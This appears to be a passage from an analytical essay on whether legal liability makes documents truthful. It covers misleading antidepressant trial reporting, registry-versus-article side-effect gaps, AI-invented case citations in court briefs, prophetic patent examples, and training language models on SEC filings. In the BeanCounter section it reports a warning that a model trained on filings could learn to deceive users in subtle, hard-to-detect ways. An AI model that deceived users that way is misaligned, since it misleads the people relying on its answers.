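Public registration may have helped. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that its journals would publish only trials registered before they began, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. In the list that Turner and colleagues published, all 22 trials with a registry number led to a journal article, compared with two of the eight without a number. Outsiders can notice when a registered trial's results are missing. But the unregistered trials were probably older, and in the meantime companies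 had faced lawsuits and bad publicity over hidden antidepressant trials.

This comparison is hard to extend because, as of 2022, the FDA had approved no newer drugs of this kind for use alone against major depression. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare journal articles with registry entries instead.

### How true sentences mislead

Journals reported two trials of vilazodone, both successful, and the FDA agreed with both articles. But the drug succeeded in only two of its seven trials, and its effect looked 75% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Every claim in the two articles could be true, so checking them against their own trials would not reveal this. Screening out retracted papers would not reveal it either, since accurate articles don't get retracted over unpublished trials.

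Researchers at the company that makes desvenlafaxine used a subtler method. Two of the drug's trials, numbers 309 and 317, failed on the primary outcome. The researchers published them in a single article that pooled the patients and changed how the analysis handled dropouts. The planned method carried each dropout's last score forward to the end of the trial. The article instead used a statistical model of all the scores over time, and the pooled result became statistically significant. Pooling alone would not have done this. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials by the planned method, the effect size was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. The article disclosed that each trial had failed, starting on the fifth page of its results, but its abstract mentioned only the positive pooled result.

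Changing the outcome works in much the same way. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one measure, and a trial records ten independent measures, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real measures overlap, which lowers the figure, but authors who choose a measure after seeing the results still have much more than a 5% chance of finding an apparent success. In the 2008 study, 11 articles highlighted a success on another measure after the primary outcome had failed. Nine of them left out the failed result, and two gave it less prominence.

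Few of the articles falsely called the substitute the primary outcome or used a similar term. Most reported the favorable result first and left readers to assume that the trial had set out to test it. This practice extends well beyond antidepressants. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, from October 2026, cites an earlier comparison of 102 trials with their protocols, which found that researchers had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome in 62% of them.

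When authors choose an analysis after the trial, readers can't tell whether it is better or just happened to give a more favorable result. Turner and colleagues don't argue that the FDA's chosen methods are always the best, and the new method for dropouts may even have been an improvement.

### Side effects in the registry and in articles

Since September 2008, US law has required the results of many trials to appear on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of completion. Since 2009, entries have also had to list every *serious adverse event*, which includes deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities, whether or not the drug caused it. The company or researcher responsible for the trial submits the entry, so comparing it with the journal article is closer to comparing two statements from the same source.

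Tang, Ravaud and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, took a random sample of 300 trials whose entries listed at least one such event. They found no article for 78 of them, and for another 20 the article covered a different period or different groups of patients. The remaining 202 articles compared with the registry as follows:

| What the article reported about serious adverse events | Articles |
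|---|---|
| Did not mention them | 26 |
| Stated that there were none | 4 |
| Gave incomplete numbers | 33 |
| Gave numbers that differed from the registry | 44 |
| Gave the same numbers | 95 |

For the 30 articles in the first two rows, the registry listed more than ten serious events for 12 trials and more than 100 for six. The numbers differed in 44 cases, and the registry had the higher count in 31 of them. Only 33 of the original 300 trials had an article that gave matching numbers and described all the types of event.

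At most 48 of the 202 articles directly contradicted the registry, by reporting no events or a different number; the other discrepancies were omissions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which source is right when the two disagree, so some of the errors could be in the registry.

Studies from 2026 found similar gaps. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (Strikić and Pranić, 2026) examined 68 trials of COVID-19 treatments. All 68 registry entries reported whether anyone had died, but only 54 articles (79%) did. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found that the registry and the article gave different totals for serious events in 24 of 45 trials. The registry's total was higher in 19 of those 24.

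The omissions aren't always important. *Reporting of harms outcomes* compared articles on the weight-loss drug orlistat with the company's internal study reports. In four of the five trials, the article included at most 11% of the types of serious event, but the missing ones were mild and unrelated to the drug. The omissions in *Side-effects of MDMA-assisted psychotherapy* are more worrying. Registry entries for eight trials listed 13 serious events, while the articles listed nine. One of the four missing events was suicidal behavior by a patient who had received MDMA.

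Discrepancies are less common in some fields. *An analysis of controlled human infection studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found a discrepancy in only 3 of 34 studies in which researchers deliberately infected volunteers. Serious harm is probably rare in such studies, so there are fewer opportunities for discrepancies.

The COVID-19 trials also offer slight evidence that the registry is most complete where the law requires completeness. Entries must list every serious event but may leave out minor events below a chosen frequency. For serious events, the registry listed more affected patients than the article in 17 trials and fewer in 8. For minor events, it listed more in 14 trials and fewer in 30.

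### A reporting law without fines

Many companies and researchers don't comply with the law. In spring 2026 the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under it had submitted no results by their deadline. On March 30 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, looked at 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that results took longer to post, on average, than the one year the law allows.

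The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day and also prohibits knowingly submitting false information. But The Center Square reported in April 2026 that the FDA had issued 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021 without imposing any fines. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

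About 70% of these trials submitted results, even though a penalty that nobody pays would have no effect in the simple model of when a lie is worthwhile. Companies may want to stay on good terms with the agency that approves their drugs, and researchers with federal grants can lose funding. Others may obey a clear legal duty without calculating the risk.

### How much of the gap comes from liability?

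Government staff wrote the FDA reviews used in the antidepressant studies. They don't profit from the drug or face prosecution for the company's false statements. The company risked punishment for what it submitted, but the researchers used the reviewers' text, which was based on those submissions. The studies therefore don't directly compare text written under liability with text written without it.

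Unlike a journal's readers, the reviewers also had the raw data, knew which outcome the company had chosen in advance, and knew about the trials that failed. Failed trials missing from the journals account for more than half of the inflation in the older drugs' effect sizes. Getting them reported requires a duty to report, because liability for false statements doesn't force anyone to disclose a trial. The two are different legal tools, even if the same law contains both.

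Liability may still matter earlier, when the company collects the data. FDA statisticians can catch a switched outcome or a bad calculation, but they analyze data the company supplied, whereas the engineers in Gujarat took their own measurements. If a company invented patients, the FDA review and the journal article could agree and both be wrong. Fear of prosecution may help deter such fraud, but comparing the two accounts can't test this because both depend on the same data.

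The government doesn't write the registry entries, and nobody recalculates them from patients' records, so the registry comparison is better evidence that a legal duty makes the same people report more. But the registry also supplies a form with a space for serious events, and an empty space is harder to overlook than a missing paragraph. Some of the extra reporting may therefore come from the form, which a journal could require without any threat of a fine.

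Researchers could separate the effect of the law from the effect of the form by comparing compulsory entries with voluntary ones. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* explains that the law exempts many registered studies, including early safety trials and tests of behavioral treatments. Some researchers post results from exempt studies on the same site voluntarily. If those entries are as complete as the compulsory ones for similar studies, the form accounts for most of the completeness.

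Journals have also begun to copy the FDA's procedure without its legal powers. Under Registered Reports, they review a study's plan and provisionally accept the article before anyone knows the results. Turner and colleagues report that more than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, although few major medical journals had adopted it. The system fixes the outcomes to be measured in advance and removes editors' reason to reject a study for negative results, without changing the authors' liability.

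## Invented citations in court filings and predicted results in patents

Some court filings and patents describe things that never happened. Since 2023, many lawyers and people representing themselves have filed briefs citing nonexistent court decisions generated by a language model, which is forbidden. Patents often describe experiments that nobody has performed, which is legal if the wording follows a convention that many readers miss.

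### What a signature on a brief certifies

The federal statute on false statements exempts what parties and their lawyers submit to a judge, so the main control on briefs in federal civil cases is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Every brief must be signed by a lawyer, or by the party if they have no lawyer. By filing it, the signer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and the factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation.

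Unlike perjury law, Rule 11 generally covers carelessness. A lawyer who cites a fictitious decision, sincerely believing it is real, still breaks the rule if a reasonable inquiry would have exposed it. A judge can then reprimand the lawyer, impose a fine or, if the other side asks, make the lawyer pay the legal fees that the violation caused. The penalty must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. Judges have separate powers to dismiss a case or report a lawyer to the authorities who can suspend their license.

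### From brief to fine

The best-known case began when Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a serving cart had injured his knee on a 2019 flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers answered with a brief that cited decisions such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. Steven Schwartz had done the research with ChatGPT, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases.

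Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, couldn't find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. Mata's lawyers filed texts that also came from ChatGPT and contained more false citations. At least six of the decisions did not exist.

In June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts his ruling that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" But because the court had raised the matter itself, precedent in that circuit required him to find bad faith as well as carelessness before sanctioning them. He found it largely in what the lawyers did after Avianca challenged them. They might have escaped the fine if they had admitted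 the mistake in March.

### How many cases courts have caught

The main record of such cases is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database started in 2025 by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

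The number grew quickly at first. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 American cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in the first seven months of 2026. The worldwide count now seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had found 117 in the fourth quarter by November 23, and he attributes the decline mostly to better AI models.

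The latest figures are incomplete, however. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin had just found. Even so, the fourth-quarter pace would have to nearly double to match the third quarter, so the decline is probably real.

People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October, and lawyers for 587, according to a count by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Rule 11 applies to both groups, but lawyers can also lose their licenses. The counts don't show whether these higher stakes make lawyers more careful, because that would require knowing how many briefs each group filed with AI's help. Lawyers also have legal training and often pay for databases that make citations easy to check, so a lower error rate might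 not come from the higher stakes.

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may have less time to check citations, but they also make up much of the profession, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that they are more likely to file invented citations.

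### Why no error rate follows

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares 955 documented American cases of AI hallucinations with about 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023, a rate of roughly one in 41,000 lawsuits. Those lawsuits contain about 200 million filings.

This rate counts only recorded errors, and the true rate could be far higher. *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that many invented citations go unnoticed, that judges don't always mention the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. The denominator is also too broad, since many filings are routine notices that cite no cases.

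A better denominator would be the number of briefs drafted with AI, but nobody has counted them. *The New Pro Se* (2026) provides the closest estimate for one group, people representing themselves in two broad categories of federal lawsuits. It estimates that 13.9% of their recent complaints not written on standard forms showed signs of AI drafting, after subtracting the share of similar complaints that showed such signs before ChatGPT. Complaints with these signs contained more citations than others, but the study's estimate doesn't show how many were false.

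To measure the true rate of invented citations, researchers would have to draw a random sample of briefs and look up every citation. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) did something similar for 50 academic surveys of research on language models and found that about 0.14% of their references were fabricated. Its first version had reported 17% because the software made errors in extracting and classifying the references. When fabrications are this rare, even a good checker can inflate the count. One that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine references would report a rate of about 1.14%, roughly eight times the true rate.

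### An unusually easy error to catch

Anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a cited decision exists. The opposing lawyers have a strong reason to check, because a fake citation can discredit the other side's whole argument, and the judge or a clerk may check too. Lawyers who find false citations are sometimes paid for it. A federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Readers of company filings and tax returns rarely have both such a clear motive to look for errors and such an easy way to find them.

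Other errors in briefs are harder to catch. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted five kinds of false citation into excerpts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed. They then tested how many an automated checker could find:

| Error | What a checker needs | Share found with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision does not exist | A list of decisions | More than 80% |
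| The name and the reference belong to different decisions | A list of decisions | More than 80% |
| The page number is wrong | The decision with its official page numbers | 53% |
| The quotation is not exact | The text of the decision | 95% |
| The decision does not support the argument | The text, and an understanding of it | 83% |

GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these shares understate what current ones could do. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were wrong. The free database it used lacks some genuine decisions, so failing to find a decision there does not prove that somebody invented it. Page numbers were hard to check partly because many are available only in paid databases.

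The checker also found more than ten mistakes by the briefs' human authors, such as misquotations and wrong volume numbers. Courts rarely punish such mistakes.

As outright inventions become rarer, subtler errors may make up more of the problem. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not appear in the real decisions he had cited. His "correction" removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the decisions. The court made the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, pay $2,500 personally.

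Opposing lawyers' checks on each other are also less effective when both sides use AI. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it, as Amir (2026) reports in *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*.

### Why the penalties didn't prevent it

The relevant part of Rule 11 has barely changed since 1993, but the way people write briefs has changed. Liu and colleagues note that invented citations were rare before language models. Before 2023, a lawyer who invented a decision had to make up the judge, the facts and the reasoning, and would have known it was a lie. Now a language model can invent the decision, and the lawyer can file it without knowing it is fictitious.

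Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal writing tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT, each the default for free users in its day, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share that was invented or mismatched fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.2% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If such errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 74% chance of containing at least one at the 6.6% rate, and about a 22% chance at the 1.2% rate. Whatever the penalty for false citations, a lawyer who files the draft without reading it passes these errors on to the court.

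The typical penalty is also small. Only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers record a payment of more than $1, and the median is $3,000, according to Vaquill. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs ten minutes to check each of 20 citations, so checking them all costs $1,000. If skipping the check carries a 10% chance of getting caught, and 27% of those caught pay $3,000, the expected payment is $81. That leaves out embarrassment, lost clients and possible suspension, which probably worry lawyers more. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries.

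Courts also vary in how severely they react. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations, but the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful. Even a direct warning can fail. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that an Alabama lawyer promised not to cite made-up decisions again, then did so at the end of the next sentence.

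Penalties don't seem to explain the decline in 2026 either. By Langham's figures, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the American cases from 2025 but 9% of those from the first seven months of 2026. Better drafting tools are a more likely cause, though publicity about earlier fines may have made some lawyers more careful.

Florida has added a more specific duty for filers, who must now verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they have cited them accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The most effective wording in the oath experiments also named the particular task. But Florida's rule doesn't cover invented facts, which AI drafting can also produce. In a New Mexico murder appeal, a lawyer's filing contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in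 murder conviction appeal*.

### Experiments that nobody performed

Patent applicants have similar legal duties. Anyone who submits a paper to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office makes a certification much like the one in Rule 11 and is subject to the statute on false statements to the government. Inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in an application also owe the office a *duty of candor*, which requires them to disclose anything they know that matters to whether the invention qualifies for a patent. If they deliberately deceive the office about something important enough, a court can rule the whole patent unenforceable, which for a successful drug would cost far more than any fine for a fake citation.

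Yet the office allows *prophetic examples*, descriptions of experiments that nobody has carried out, sometimes with predicted results. An inventor can patent something without having built it, provided the application explains it well enough for a specialist to make and use it. Prophetic examples help inventors who can't yet afford a laboratory, and they let a company that has tested three compounds describe how it expects thirty similar ones to behave. Because the patent generally goes to whoever files first, waiting for results can be risky.

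Prophetic examples are common. Janet Freilich, a law professor, estimated in 2019 that at least 17% of the examples in American chemistry and biology patents were prophetic. They are hard to count exactly because patents seldom label them and the main clue is verb tense.

### A difference of one verb

The office's manual for examiners tells applicants not to describe a prophetic example in the past tense. Compare two sentences that might appear in a patent:

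- The compound lowered blood pressure in rats by 12%.
- The compound lowers blood pressure in rats by 12%.

By convention, a patent result written in the past tense reports an experiment, while one in the present tense can be a prediction, even if it gives the same precise figure. Scientists also use the present tense for well-established facts, such as "aspirin lowers fever", so a reader who doesn't know the convention could take the prediction as the more certain of the two.

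Some prophetic examples are vivid. A patent on treating pain with botulinum toxin describes a 46-year-old woman with arthritic pain near her shoulder who feels much better within a week of an injection. The example is in the present tense, which signals that nobody had treated such a patient.

Courts take the tense of a patent example seriously. In 2003 a federal appeals court considered a patent on Taq polymerase, an enzyme used to copy DNA. One example described a purification procedure in the past tense, although the inventors had never carried it out as written. The court upheld the finding that this was a deliberate misrepresentation, and a trial judge later held the patent unenforceable. The opposing company had exposed the problem during a lawsuit. Few patents are ever litigated, and patent examiners have no laboratories for repeating experiments.

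Scientists pay much less attention to tense than courts do. Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, another law professor, examined 100 randomly chosen patents that contained only prophetic examples and that a scientific article or book had cited for a specific point. They reported in *Science* in 2019 that 99 of the 100 citations did not make clear that the information was prophetic. With a sample of this size, the true share is very likely above 94% for citations of this kind of patent, but the result does not cover all scientific citations of patents.

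The patents may contain no false statement. The error occurs when a scientist later writes that an earlier team "showed" the effect, usually in an article that carries far less legal risk than the patent. Even if the prediction turns out to be correct, the reader believes in evidence that doesn't exist. Freilich and Ouellette argued for clearer labels. In 2021 the patent office reminded applicants to distinguish predictions from results, but it did not require a label.

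A language model can make the same mistake as the scientists. The two sentences about blood pressure differ by a single word, and a model trained on either will learn to link the compound with the same 12% reduction. Software that turns patents into a table of compounds and effects discards the verb. Translation can also lose the distinction, since some languages, such as Chinese, have no verb tenses. AI drafting could make prophetic examples more common, because a model can generate a plausible experiment as easily as a plausible court decision. If the applicant describes the experiment in the present tense, no opponent can discredit it by showing that it never took place.

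## Company filings as training data for language models

Developers already train language models on patents, presumably including the prophetic examples in them. IBM trained its Granite models on US patents granted since 1975 and on annual and quarterly company reports from 1934 to 2022, among other sources (IBM Community, 2023). IBM describes such sources as "trusted data". According to two proposals, legal liability itself makes company filings and similar documents more truthful than other training text.

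### How a model learns from a filing

A language model learns by predicting text. Software splits each document into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its penalty, called the *loss*, is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss.

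If a company writes that "revenue rose 12%" and the model had given "12" a probability of 0.2, the loss for "12" is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. The loss doesn't depend on whether revenue really rose by 12%, or on the legal consequences for the finance chief if it didn't.

Developers can still influence what a model learns through *data curation*, which means choosing, weighting, cleaning or labeling the training text. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a typical example, describes a small model trained on about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. Its developers used filters that remove duplicates and score pages for general quality or educational value, but these filters don't check whether a page's claims are true. In one data source, the minimum educational score excluded about three quarters of the documents.

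### The BeanCounter collection

Wang and Levy of the University of Chicago gathered 159 billion tokens for *BeanCounter* (2024) from EDGAR, the SEC's public database of filings. They argue that this text is more likely to be truthful than web text because the companies "face civil and criminal penalties" if it is not. It is also new to many models, since less than 0.1% of it appears in C4, a widely used collection of web pages.

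Their software downloaded every submission from January 1996 to the end of 2023, including attachments. It extracted the text and discarded very short documents and standardized forms with little prose, which left the 159 billion tokens. It then removed documents at least 80% similar to another, leaving 111 billion tokens.

Two of these steps could make the collection less accurate. First, the software deleted all numeric tables, which would include balance sheets and income statements, the part of a filing that auditors check most closely. It kept the notes to the accounts, but it also kept all the unaudited prose. Second, when the software found near-duplicates, it kept the one filed first. A company that corrects its annual report may refile most of the same text, so the software could keep the original and discard the correction.

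Wang and Levy also say that chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the filings. But the rule they cite covers annual and quarterly reports. With their attachments, these reports supply 22.6 billion tokens, about 14% of the total. Much of the rest is fund prospectuses, loan agreements and announcements.

One of their sample texts is a 2014 announcement by the drug company Progenics. It gives the quarter's net income ($37.0 million), predicts that a partner will apply for approval of a new form of a drug by mid-2015, and quotes the chief executive on the drug's "extraordinary progress". A false income figure could lead to a lawsuit, but a safe harbor may protect the forecast, and the praise is too vague to sue over. A model trained on the announcement gets no indication of these differences.

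Wang and Levy used the SEC's enforcement cases to identify companies caught committing fraud, and moved their text into a separate file of 0.3 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the total. Dyck and colleagues estimated that around 10% of large companies commit fraud in a given year, so most text from fraudulent companies is probably still in the main collection.

### Tests of politeness and finance

In their abstract, Wang and Levy call the greater factuality of filings a hypothesis, although elsewhere they state it as a fact. Their experiments tested other things. They took two small models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-1.5, trained each on another billion tokens from BeanCounter, and compared it with the original:

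| Test | Pythia-1.4B, before and after | Phi-1.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated toxic | 5.8%, 3.9% | 2.2%, 1.8% |
| Finding names in loan agreements and similar contracts (score out of 1) | 0.72, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.74 |
| Judging whether news is good or bad for a share price (score out of 1) | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.93, 0.95 |
| Difficult questions in many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 11.3%, 11.3% | 17.0%, 12.5% |
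| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 25.0%, 26.7% | 27.3%, 24.8% |

Toxic responses fell by 33% in one model and 18% in the other. This is a useful result, but it doesn't show that the models became more truthful, because toxicity here means rude or hateful language, and accounts can be false without containing any, as Enron's were. The finance tests measure how well a model labels names and opinions, which doesn't require determining whether a sentence is true.

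The appendix lists five general tests, covering reasoning, following instructions and exam questions, but none measures truthfulness. The two sets of exam questions come closest because answering them takes some factual knowledge. Phi-1.5 did worse on both after training on filings. The paper cites TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, but reports no scores on it. Wang and Levy trained each model only once, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

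The BeanCounter researchers also didn't check a sample of the dataset's claims against outside evidence. A rough check takes little effort. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) describes one that used 40 answers drawn at random from its training data. A language model compared the doubtful claims with outside sources and found clear errors in 11 of the 40 answers (27.5%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 43%). The sample was small and nobody confirmed the model's verdicts, but the result was enough to show that the data had a serious problem.

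Wang and Levy warn that a model trained on their data could learn to deceive users in ways that are hard to detect, because companies have a financial interest in how they look and a filing may follow the rules while being "subtly misleading". Such a model would learn to produce sentences like Facebook's warning that someone might misuse its users' data, which Facebook wrote after someone already had.

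### Later models trained on filings

Only one truthfulness result has turned up for a model trained mostly on filings, and it is discouraging. For *Domain Adaptation of Llama3-70B-Instruct through Continual Pre-Training and Model Merging* (2024), Siriwardhana, McQuade and colleagues trained a large model from Meta on 20 billion tokens of SEC data. Its scores fell on TruthfulQA and three other sets of general tests, but recovered significantly when the researchers merged the new model with the original by combining the two models' internal numbers.

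This result doesn't show that filings are untruthful. The original model had been given extra training in answering questions, and training on any large amount of raw text can undo some of that. To learn whether the filings caused the result, the researchers would have had to train a second copy on the same amount of ordinary text. The questions in TruthfulQA are also about popular misconceptions, which filings rarely discuss.

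Ponnock (2025), in *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models*, trained two small models on 400 million tokens of prose from filings. Their loss on other filings fell mainly during the first 200 million tokens and then leveled off, which Ponnock attributes to the regularity of financial language. The study measured only loss, which a model can lower by learning the stock phrases that companies reuse every year. Ponnock says future work should test the models on practical tasks.

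Other developers have used filings to teach models financial vocabulary. *'Finance Wizard' at the FinLLM Challenge Task* (2024) describes a model for summarizing financial text, and *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes a system for checking compliance with accounting standards. Both projects trained on annual reports, but neither needed the reports to be true, since a model can, for example, accurately summarize a false report.

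Developers may also prefer official documents to avoid being sued themselves, but text that is legally safe to copy isn't necessarily true. In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) assembled more than 132 million documents that they consider safe to use under copyright and contract law. They left out Wikipedia because its license requires attribution, which a language model can hardly provide.

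### Superharddata

Gregory Beier's *Superharddata*, posted in January 2026, makes the broadest case for choosing text by liability. Beier objects that training treats a Reddit comment about nuclear physics and a peer-reviewed safety audit much alike, and argues that developers should instead classify information by the "liability pressure" on the people who produced it. The name comes from superhard materials such as diamond. By analogy, the best text is supposed to resist distortion under scrutiny, hold up against attack and keep its meaning over time.

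Beier lists seven "Truth Bridges", areas of life in which errors have consequences for the people who make them. An earlier version, *The Atlas of Accountability* (2025), had fourteen, from meteorology to solvency. Beier also wants people to write new text of this kind, in a standard format that records their judgments and under which they are legally accountable for those judgments. *The Beier Protocol* (November 2025) sets out one such format.

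Beier is right that the loss calculation ignores the consequences of an error for the writer, and a record of who stood behind a claim could be useful. Beier also accepts that models would make some things up whatever their training data. The paper's abstract describes definitions, a catalog and a design, but no experiment or measurement of error rates. Materials scientists call a material superhard if its hardness exceeds 40 gigapascals. Beier's abstract gives no comparable scale for text, so two people could easily disagree about which documents qualify.

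Beier's central idea is that duties to clients, fraud law and the need to survive act as a natural "loss function". The comparison is weak. A training loss applies to every token and changes the model immediately, whereas legal penalties apply only to errors that somebody detects and the law covers, often years later, and they fall on the writer. Liability can therefore help a model only if it makes writers more accurate, and Beier would need to show that it does.

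The examples also combine liability with verification. Reviewers check safety audits, and forecasts can be compared with the next day's weather, without anyone going to court. Evidence from tax returns and Gujarat's pollution audits suggests that outside checking can greatly improve accuracy even when legal penalties don't increase. A classification based on liability alone could therefore rank an unchecked claim in a company's prose above a well-checked weather record.

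### How far filings could lower the average error rate

Even if filings are much more accurate than other text, they can't improve a large collection by much. Suppose that 1% of the claims in filings and 5% of those in web text are false. If a fraction s of the claims come from filings, the average error rate is

s × 1% + (1 − s) × 5%

With filings at 10% of the mixture, the average is 4.6%. To halve the original 5%, filings would have to make up 62.5%.

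A share of 10% is already unrealistic for a large model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, computer code and scientific or technical text. All 111 billion tokens of deduplicated filings would make up less than 0.5% of such a mixture and would lower the average error rate only to about 4.98%. Reaching 10% would mean using every filing more than 21 times, whereas Beam's developers used their text 1.7 times on average. These figures assume that filings contain as many checkable claims per token as web text. If they contain fewer because of boilerplate, the benefit is smaller.

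The improvement in the average is also limited to the subjects that filings cover. If filings are 10% of the mixture, web pages about business are another 10%, and the rest is about other subjects, the error rate for text about business falls from 5% to 3%. It stays at 5% for first aid or medieval history, which filings don't cover. In BeanCounter, banking and financial services have the most text. Pharmaceutical companies are also well represented, but a filing describes a drug from the point of view of the company selling it.

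Developers might gain more by removing bad text than by adding good text. If the worst tenth of web text had an error rate of 20% and the rest averaged 3.3%, deleting that tenth would lower the overall rate from 5% to 3.3%. Developers would have to identify the worst tenth, which is difficult, but they already run every page through filters.

### Does more accurate text produce a more accurate model?

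An average error rate matters only if models trained on more accurate text make fewer false statements. There is one good theoretical reason to expect this. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a model may learn to distinguish truth from falsehood because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. After several true sentences, a model will predict the text better if it treats another true one as more likely. In tests on one of Meta's models, placing false sentences before a statement affected how the model completed it.

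If this is how models learn about truth, a consistently accurate body of text could help more than the average suggests. But the benefit might appear only when a user's question resembles a filing. Source labels might extend the benefit to other questions.

Errors that many writers share are especially harmful. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes very small models trained on equal amounts of correct and incorrect material. When all the wrong answers followed one consistent false rule, the models preferred the correct answer 47% of the time, no better than chance. With two competing false rules, they preferred it to a given wrong answer 79% of the time, but the total probability they gave to correct answers stayed at about 48%. Adding a second false rule seems to have divided the probability of a wrong answer between two errors without reducing the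 total.

Company filings can repeat the same error across many companies. Hundreds of SPACs, for example, made the same mistake in accounting for warrants and described their accounting in nearly identical language. In training data drawn from their filings before the corrections, the mistake would have looked like the standard rule.

Models can also pick up the style of accurate writing without the accuracy. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models track what is true or only what sounds true. The researchers gave each model labeled examples that were obviously true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Models did not improve steadily as training went on, but switched back and forth between tracking what is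 true and tracking what sounds true. Legal text may carry the same risk, since early models trained on legal writing with mostly genuine citations still invented court decisions and cited them in the correct format.

### Errors from error-free text

Even perfect training text would not eliminate false statements from a language model's output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves this by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of sorting an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. Any model that generates text can also do the sorting, by treating statements to which it assigns high probability as valid. If the training text doesn't give it enough information to sort well, it will also make errors when it generates.

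Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, the model has too little data to distinguish the right date from other plausible ones. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to a *base model*, which has not been further trained to answer questions. A developer can reduce such errors afterwards, for example by training the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information.

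Filings contain many facts that a language model sees only once in training, such as how many people a small company employed at one factory in 2009. The figure may be correct, and an executive may have risked prison over it, but that doesn't give the model more examples to learn it from.

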